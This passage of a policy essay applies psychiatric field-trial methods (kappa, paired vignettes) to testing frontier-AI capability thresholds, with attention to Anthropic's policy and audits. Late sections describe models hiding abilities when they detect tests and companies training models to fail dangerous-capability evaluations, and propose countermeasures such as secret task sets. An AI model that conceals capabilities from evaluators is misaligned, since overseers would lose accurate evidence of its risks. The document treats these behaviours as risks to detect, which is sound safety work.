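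The officials would have no product to sell, but their schedule would be difficult because the paper calls for them to publish the scale within six months and test it against real incidents. There are many cyberattacks to test it against but few biological attacks or cases of loss of control, so the levels for the worst dangers would still depend heavily on expert judgement. A model's level may also change when someone gives it better tools, whereas a known virus usually stays at the biosafety level that laboratories assign it.

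Government authors can come under pressure as well. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it. Outsiders therefore couldn't criticise its wording, as they can with Anthropic's public thresholds.

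In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants lawmakers to write at least the main rules. What he calls an early outline of the legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. He presents Anthropic's recent voluntary steps as a start on following it.

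Amodei runs a company that the law would regulate, so the questions about the veterans' campaign apply to him too. Strict rules could take up Anthropic's time and money, particularly while it is among the leaders, which makes his support more credible. They could also suit a large company that already employs the specialists needed to comply. A good test would be whether he still supports a version that lets people Anthropic did not choose decide the final wording. Anthropic's policy is some evidence that he would, since it favours having third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

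Congress would also have to decide whether its thresholds replace those of the states. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for federal action in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Londono (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state rules, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposes overriding state rules unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. A single national threshold would spare developers conflicting definitions, but if Congress set it badly, no state could protect its residents with a stricter one.

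Changing who sets the thresholds won't by itself give anyone better evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the audits of AI companies that people are discussing. The companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may do well on a safety benchmark because its training taught it to game the test. She therefore wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can criticise it and develop better methods. Hooker's study could persuade psychiatrists who disliked its conclusion because they could read how she had done it. Few outsiders can yet read how the evidence behind a ruling on an AI threshold was produced.

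## How could a threshold be tested before it is adopted, and revised afterwards?

No AI company appears to have published a test of whether evaluators apply a draft threshold consistently. Most methods used in psychiatric field trials would also suit AI thresholds. The main difficulty is that few advanced models exist to run a trial on.

### How many cases does a trial need?

A kappa from a small trial can be far from the figure that a larger trial would give. For a yes-or-no label, its standard error is approximately:

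standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of cases) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 71.1% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.48. With 40 cases, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40) / 0.289, or about 0.20, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.86. On the scale used for DSM-5, that interval extends from "unacceptable" to "excellent". To reduce the standard error to 0.10, the target for the DSM-5 trials, the evaluators would need about 153 cases, which would take a company that releases five major models a year about three decades to collect.

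Written descriptions of models, some real and some invented, can fill the gap. *Applying Nociplastic Pain Criteria in Chronic Musculoskeletal Conditions*, a study of how clinicians classify pain, gives two reasons for using written cases: every assessor sees exactly the same case, and researchers can include combinations of features that are too rare to study in real life. Organisers who write their own cases can also choose what proportion describe dangerous models, which greatly affects how many cases they need.

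| Share of cases each evaluator calls dangerous | Chance agreement | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 394 |
| 17.5% | 71.1% | 153 |
| 50% | 50% | 51 |

(All three rows assume that the evaluators agree on 85% of cases.)

The APA recruited extra patients with rare disorders for the same reason. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*, 50 patients from each diagnostic group at a site would probably give a precise enough kappa, however common the disorder was. The APA weighted its results afterwards, but AI developers can't do this because nobody knows what share of future models will be dangerous. They could instead report agreement separately for dangerous and safe cases, and show what kappa would be at several base rates.

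The results of a trial with 51 cases will also look too good if most of the cases are easy. Organisers should therefore include many cases close to the threshold and report the results for those cases separately.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one feature

A kappa measures how much evaluators agree, but it doesn't identify the wording that causes them to disagree. To find such wording while drafting ICD-11, the World Health Organization (WHO) gave clinicians pairs of short written cases, called vignettes, which tested particular changes to the guidelines. *Developing a science of clinical utility in diagnostic classification systems* outlines the programme of field studies that included this work. If two cases differ in only one feature and clinicians get just one of them wrong, the clause about that feature is probably unclear.

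*Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11* describes an early study of this kind (Keeley et al., 2016), in which 1,738 clinicians from 76 countries diagnosed cases related to stress and loss. The clinicians could tell prolonged grief disorder, a new diagnosis, from normal grief. But they did not consistently apply the draft's description of re-experiencing, a PTSD symptom in which a person relives the traumatic event, and the WHO revised the wording.

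In *The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11*, Claudino, Pike and colleagues (2019) show the method in more detail. They randomly assigned 2,288 mental health professionals to use either the old ICD-10 guidelines or the ICD-11 draft, without telling them which. Each professional diagnosed two cases, checked the required features of the chosen diagnosis one by one, and could then change the answer. Anyone who had not chosen the intended diagnosis had to explain why, without being told that the answer was wrong.

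One pair of cases tested how clinicians judge recovery from anorexia. Both patients had regained a healthy weight, one less than a year ago and the other more than a year ago. Under the draft, only the first still had anorexia. Clinicians using the draft were right about the first patient 84.6% of the time but about the second only 38.4% of the time, and 53.1% said the second still had anorexia.

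Follow-up questions showed that, of the 69 clinicians who wrongly kept the diagnosis, all but seven recognised that the patient had been well for at least a year, so these clinicians had understood the case but not applied the rule. Some may have thought they were supposed to give a diagnosis from any time in the patient's life, although the instructions specified a current one.

Claudino and colleagues write that virtually all the clinicians who answered incorrectly changed their answer after checking the features, and conclude that training would help a great deal. But in their results, only 15 of the 69 did so. Counting those 15 as correct would raise the share of correct answers to about 50%, which suggests that training alone could not make up for the problems with the wording.

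The WHO revised the wording. The final guidelines explain that a patient in recovery keeps the diagnosis until the recovery is "full and lasting", and they add a label for patients who have reached a normal weight. But they give a year without intensive treatment only as an example, so clinicians still have to judge how long the recovery must last. The study tested the draft, so it can't show whether the new text works better.

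When asked about the anorexia guidelines, 89.2% of clinicians rated them "quite" or "extremely" clear, so their opinions of the draft would not have revealed the problem. An AI company that asks its evaluators whether a threshold is clear could get the same reassuring answer.

A pair of cases can also differ in a feature that should not affect the judgement. Weight is not part of the definition of binge eating disorder, yet clinicians using the draft recognised the disorder in 90.5% of cases when the patient was obese and 82.4% when the patient was slightly overweight. An AI trial could describe the same model twice and change only the developer's name. If a company's staff were more lenient when the model was their own, the organisers would have found a bias that they could not remove by rewording the threshold.

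The two cases in a pair should differ only in the feature being tested. Claudino and colleagues tested whether clinicians would recognise binges that only felt large to the patient, but one patient in the pair was of normal weight and the other was slightly overweight, so the cases differed in two ways. Weight probably mattered little, because it made no significant difference in another pair about the same disorder, but a pair matched for weight would have settled the question.

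### One model with two baselines

The same method could test Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators might be unsure whether to compare a model with the AI of 2023, which appears in the threshold only as an example, or with today's tools, as the word "currently" suggests.

Suppose evaluators read two profiles of one model. In both, teams without a leading specialist used the model to complete eight of ten harmless research projects that stand in for the real task. Only the comparison differs:

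- **Profile A:** similar teams with the best AI models of 2023 completed one project.
- **Profile B:** similar teams with the best AI models of 2025 completed seven projects.

If Anthropic means the 2023 baseline to be binding, profile A supports a yes. Profile B doesn't contain the comparison that the threshold requires, so the right answer is "cannot tell". The organisers could give 50 evaluators the current wording. Another 50 could get a revision that removes "currently" and makes 2023 a fixed baseline instead of an example. Each evaluator would judge both profiles, with unrelated cases in between to make the difference less obvious. The results might look like this:

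| Wording | Profile | Yes | No | Cannot tell | Chance that two evaluators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | A | 40 | 4 | 6 | 65% |
| Current | B | 20 | 22 | 8 | 37% |
| Revised | A | 42 | 3 | 5 | 71% |
| Revised | B | 3 | 5 | 42 | 71% |

In this invented result, the current wording works fairly well when the profile includes the right baseline. When it doesn't, some evaluators accept whatever comparison they are given, and others seem to fill in the missing baseline themselves. The organisers would then ask each evaluator which comparison they used and which words led them to it. If most pointed to "currently", Anthropic could remove that word and keep the rest.

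With 50 evaluators for each wording, the trial could reliably detect a large improvement, such as an increase in correct answers from 55% to 80%. Detecting an increase from 70% to 80% would require almost 300 for each wording. The WHO could invite 7,582 clinicians from a standing network to join the eating disorder study. Far fewer people are qualified to judge a biological weapons threshold, so AI trials will mostly find serious faults and miss small ones.

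A good result would show only that evaluators understand the baseline in the same way, not that 2023 is the right year.

### Who should run the trial, and who should take part?

The APA's central research team designed and analysed the DSM-5 trials so that the groups who wrote the criteria would not evaluate their own work. An AI company that wants the same protection could ask an outside organisation to write the cases and analyse the answers. The people who wrote the threshold would still have to record the intended answer to each case before the trial began, and if they couldn't agree on one, that would already show that the wording had failed.

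Participants in the trial should resemble the people who will apply the threshold. In the DSM-5 trials, clinicians had about four hours of training, comparable to what any clinician could get once the manual was published. AI evaluators should get only the text and guidance that future users will have. If the people who wrote the threshold explain during the trial what they meant, the results will be better than the wording alone would produce. At least half the evaluators should come from outside the company, because colleagues may interpret the wording in the same way.

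### Two teams test the same model

Written cases can't reveal disagreements that arise when people gather the evidence themselves. So after the written trial, two teams should test the same saved model separately, as two clinicians interview the same patient in a test-retest study. Each team would reach a verdict from its own results, then see the other team's results and reach a second verdict.

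Suppose one team gets a model to complete a simulated attack and concludes that it crosses the threshold, while a second team can't and concludes that it doesn't. If, after seeing each other's results, both teams agree that the first team's results meet the threshold and the second team's don't, they interpret the threshold the same way and disagreed only because they tested the model differently.

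To reduce such differences, the teams could begin with a standard protocol. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests much of its content. Testers should prompt different models in a consistent way and ask the same question in several forms, because a model may succeed with one phrasing and fail with another. They should also check whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or refused, because a refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

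After the standard protocol, each team should have a fixed amount of time to try anything else, much as the US-UK project's interviewers could follow up freely. The organisers could then compare the results of the two stages to see how much the standard protocol had missed. If free exploration often changed the verdict, they would add the successful techniques to the next version of the protocol.

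Having two teams test every model would be expensive, so companies could reserve this for models close to the threshold. The Forum describes cheaper assessments that compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, a second team would probably add little.

Even if a company retested ten saved models, its estimate of kappa would be imprecise. With an even split between dangerous and safe models and 85% agreement, the standard error would be about 0.23. The company would learn more from examining the cause of each disagreement than from the kappa.

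### When the answer is "uncertain"

Evaluators need a way to record that the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, as psychiatrists do when they make a provisional diagnosis. But an "uncertain" verdict must have fixed consequences, or a company could use it to put off a decision.

Suppose a company adds safeguards when the chance of danger is above about 2%. It could define "no" as a chance below 2%, "yes" as a chance above 50%, and "uncertain" as anything in between. Both "yes" and "uncertain" would require the full safeguards. An "uncertain" verdict would also start a fixed period of further testing, perhaps 30 days. If the case were still unresolved at the end of that period, it would count as a "yes".

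This rule would make some disagreements harmless. If one evaluator put the chance at 40% and another at 60%, they would give different verdicts but require the same safeguards. Disagreements around 2% would matter because one evaluator would add safeguards and the other would not. A trial should therefore report how often evaluators agree on the safeguards as well as on the verdict.

The consequences of an "uncertain" verdict affect how people will use it. If "uncertain" required less protection than "yes", a company would have a reason to stay uncertain. If it required much more work than "no", evaluators might round a 3% chance down to 1%. Companies should also publish how often evaluators choose "uncertain". If they chose it for a quarter of all models, the threshold would need better wording or better tests.

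### Publishing the disagreements

Even careful reviewers of AI policies tend to resolve their disagreements before anyone else can measure them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They published the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check each judgment. But one researcher first assigned each score, and others reviewed it until few disagreements remained. Readers therefore can't tell how often two people working alone would have given the same score, even though Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might differ.

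The organisers of a threshold trial should record each evaluator's verdict before any discussion. They should then publish how many evaluators they used, how they chose them, how many times each one judged that the threshold had been crossed, and how often the evaluators agreed on dangerous cases and on safe ones. If the evaluators later reach a consensus, the company can publish that too.

The company should also announce in advance what result would make it rewrite the threshold. The APA did not do this. It set a target for kappa but said that the trials alone would not determine which diagnoses entered DSM-5. It left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder but kept major depression, although both had low kappas. Keeping major depression was reasonable, since clinics could hardly stop diagnosing it. But a company with an unreliable draft threshold could keep the old one in force while it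 revises the draft.

### Are written cases too tidy?

Evaluators may agree on a one-page summary of the evidence about a model but not on the 300-page file behind it, because real evidence is long, contradictory and incomplete. *Surveys in clinical research* warns that written cases may be less robust than encounters with real patients, because they condense the information into a fixed description. It adds that most of the evidence for using written cases to assess clinicians comes from low-risk conditions. Decisions about dangerous AI are high-risk, so AI developers should not assume that written cases will work as well for them.

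*The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of vignette studies in health care, recommends drawing on real data and clinical expertise to make cases credible. An AI trial could use actual test transcripts, with failed attempts and conflicting expert opinions left in. It could also give some evaluators the full file and others a summary. If the two groups reached different verdicts, the organisers would know that the summaries had left out something important.

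The WHO tested its draft guidelines on written cases and also had clinicians use them with patients, as in the study by Reed and colleagues. The written cases were good for finding confusing clauses, while testing with patients showed whether the guidelines worked in practice.

### Will companies train models to pass?

If a threshold is precise, a company knows exactly which test results to avoid. Developers usually want high scores on tests, but a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities can delay a release. A company could train a model to fail or refuse the published tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact.

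Companies can publish the definition of a threshold without publishing every task used to test for it. An outside organisation could keep a second set of tasks secret and compare a model's results on the two sets. If the model completed 70% of the secret tasks but only 30% of equally difficult published ones, the company would have to explain the gap. After each round of testing, the organisation could publish its secret tasks so that outsiders could check their quality, and write new ones for the next round.

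Vague wording would not solve the problem, because a company that wants to avoid a threshold can argue about the meaning of "significant" without training the model.

### What if the model knows it is being tested?

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell a test from ordinary use. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic also warns that AI systems could manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

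The hardest objection to answer is that a model might hide an ability from both test teams. A field trial measures agreement, and the teams would agree, wrongly, that the model lacks the ability. Psychiatrists have a similar problem with patients who fake or conceal symptoms, but they can often ask relatives or check old records. Evaluators could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

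A field trial can at least show whether a threshold gives evaluators a clear rule for cases where they suspect a model is hiding its capabilities. The organisers could write two profiles with the same low scores, and note in only one of them that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. If some evaluators ignored the remarks and others changed their verdict to "uncertain", the threshold would need a rule for such cases.

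### Can a trial keep up?

Psychiatric field trials are slow by the standards of AI. Claudino and colleagues collected their data in 2014 and 2015 and published the results in 2019. Anthropic updated its policy four times between late February and early July 2026, so the wording tested in a trial on that schedule would have been replaced before the results were published.

A written trial can be quick. Claudino and colleagues worked online in five languages and tested eight questions at once. A company testing one clause could write a few pairs of cases, send them to 100 evaluators and analyse the answers within weeks. It could reuse older cases to check that the new clause had not made other parts of the threshold less clear. For an urgent change, it could adopt the new wording provisionally and run the trial within a set period, such as 60 days.

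Having two teams test separately would take longer, but they wouldn't have to repeat the tests for every change of wording. If only the definition changed, new evaluators could apply the revised definition to the results the teams had already collected, provided those results contained the evidence it required.

### How psychiatrists revise the DSM now

The APA no longer waits for a new edition of its manual to consider changes. Anyone can submit a proposal, with supporting evidence, through its website at any time. A steering committee screens the proposals and sends the promising ones to specialists for review. The APA then invites public comments, after which its trustees and the Assembly that represents its members make the final decision. A proposal for a new diagnosis must include evidence that clinicians can apply it reliably and that it would be useful in practice.

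*Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* defines usefulness as how well the DSM helps clinicians do their work, including communicating with patients and other practitioners. An AI threshold would be useful in the same sense if it helped a company choose the right safeguards and explain the choice to outsiders.

Prolonged grief disorder entered the DSM through this process in 2022. Adults can be diagnosed 12 months after a death under the DSM, but after six months under ICD-11. The vignette study had shown that clinicians could recognise the disorder, but neither organisation could use a test of wording to decide how long grief should last before it counts as a disorder.

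The APA is also planning a successor to DSM-5. In January 2026, a committee on the manual's future published its first proposals. The committee proposed giving more attention to patients' functioning and social circumstances, and considered how to include biological markers as the evidence improves. These changes could improve validity, but each new element would add another point on which clinicians could disagree, so the next manual will need its own field trials.

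### Change logs and public comment

Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. The APA publishes a draft and invites comments first, but Anthropic doesn't have to. After the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic reported that readers had found two places where the language could be clearer, one of them the threshold for AI research. It revised both on April 2, five weeks after the rewrite. A short comment period or a written trial could have exposed the same problems while the text was still a draft.

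Anthropic explains some changes in the log more fully than others. In the July entry, it describes the kind of case that led it to change the AI research threshold, so a reader can judge whether the new wording deals with it. In the May entry, it says only that the new-weapons threshold now fits its concerns better. Entries would be more useful if Anthropic named the fault in the old wording, gave a case that the old and new wordings classify differently, and reported how evaluators had judged that case.

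Other companies have explained their changes less fully. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework from 2025. The earlier version described a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The later one referred only to "historical rates", which left evaluators to choose both the period and the amount of acceleration. In the same year, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and said instead that it may share documents with them. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its promises.

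### Outside reviewers and auditors

Anthropic's rules for external review require the reviewer to assess whether a risk report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and to say where they disagree. The company asks for public comments within 30 days. Since July, the rules have let it send different sections to different reviewers, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. This lets specialists work on what they know best, but it means two reviewers may never judge the same evidence. Anthropic could ask two reviewers to judge at least one of the same sections and submit their verdicts before seeing each other's.

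A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The company could therefore pass the review even if its evaluators disagreed about every threshold. Williams and Freund note that the risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Proposed standards would make such assessments easier to compare. Under STREAM, a reporting standard (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025), developers would report enough detail about their chemical and biological tests for outsiders to judge the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that follow a standard process but let auditors choose specific methods. They also define four levels of assurance, based largely on how much auditors can see and how far they must take the company's word. They recommend the lowest level for all frontier developers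 and the second for the most advanced ones in the near term; the top two are not yet feasible.

Under this proposal, every audit report would cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For capability thresholds, auditors could also report how often two auditors working separately reached the same verdict. Access to a company's secrets makes an auditor better informed, but a second auditor with the same access might still disagree.

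Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding that a model is below a cyberattack threshold might lapse when the developer gives the model new tools or ten times as much computing power per task. Thresholds could lapse in the same way. For example, evaluators can test against Anthropic's 2023 baseline only while they can still run the best models of that year. Once companies have retired those models, evaluators will have to guess what a team could have done with them, and Anthropic will need a new baseline.
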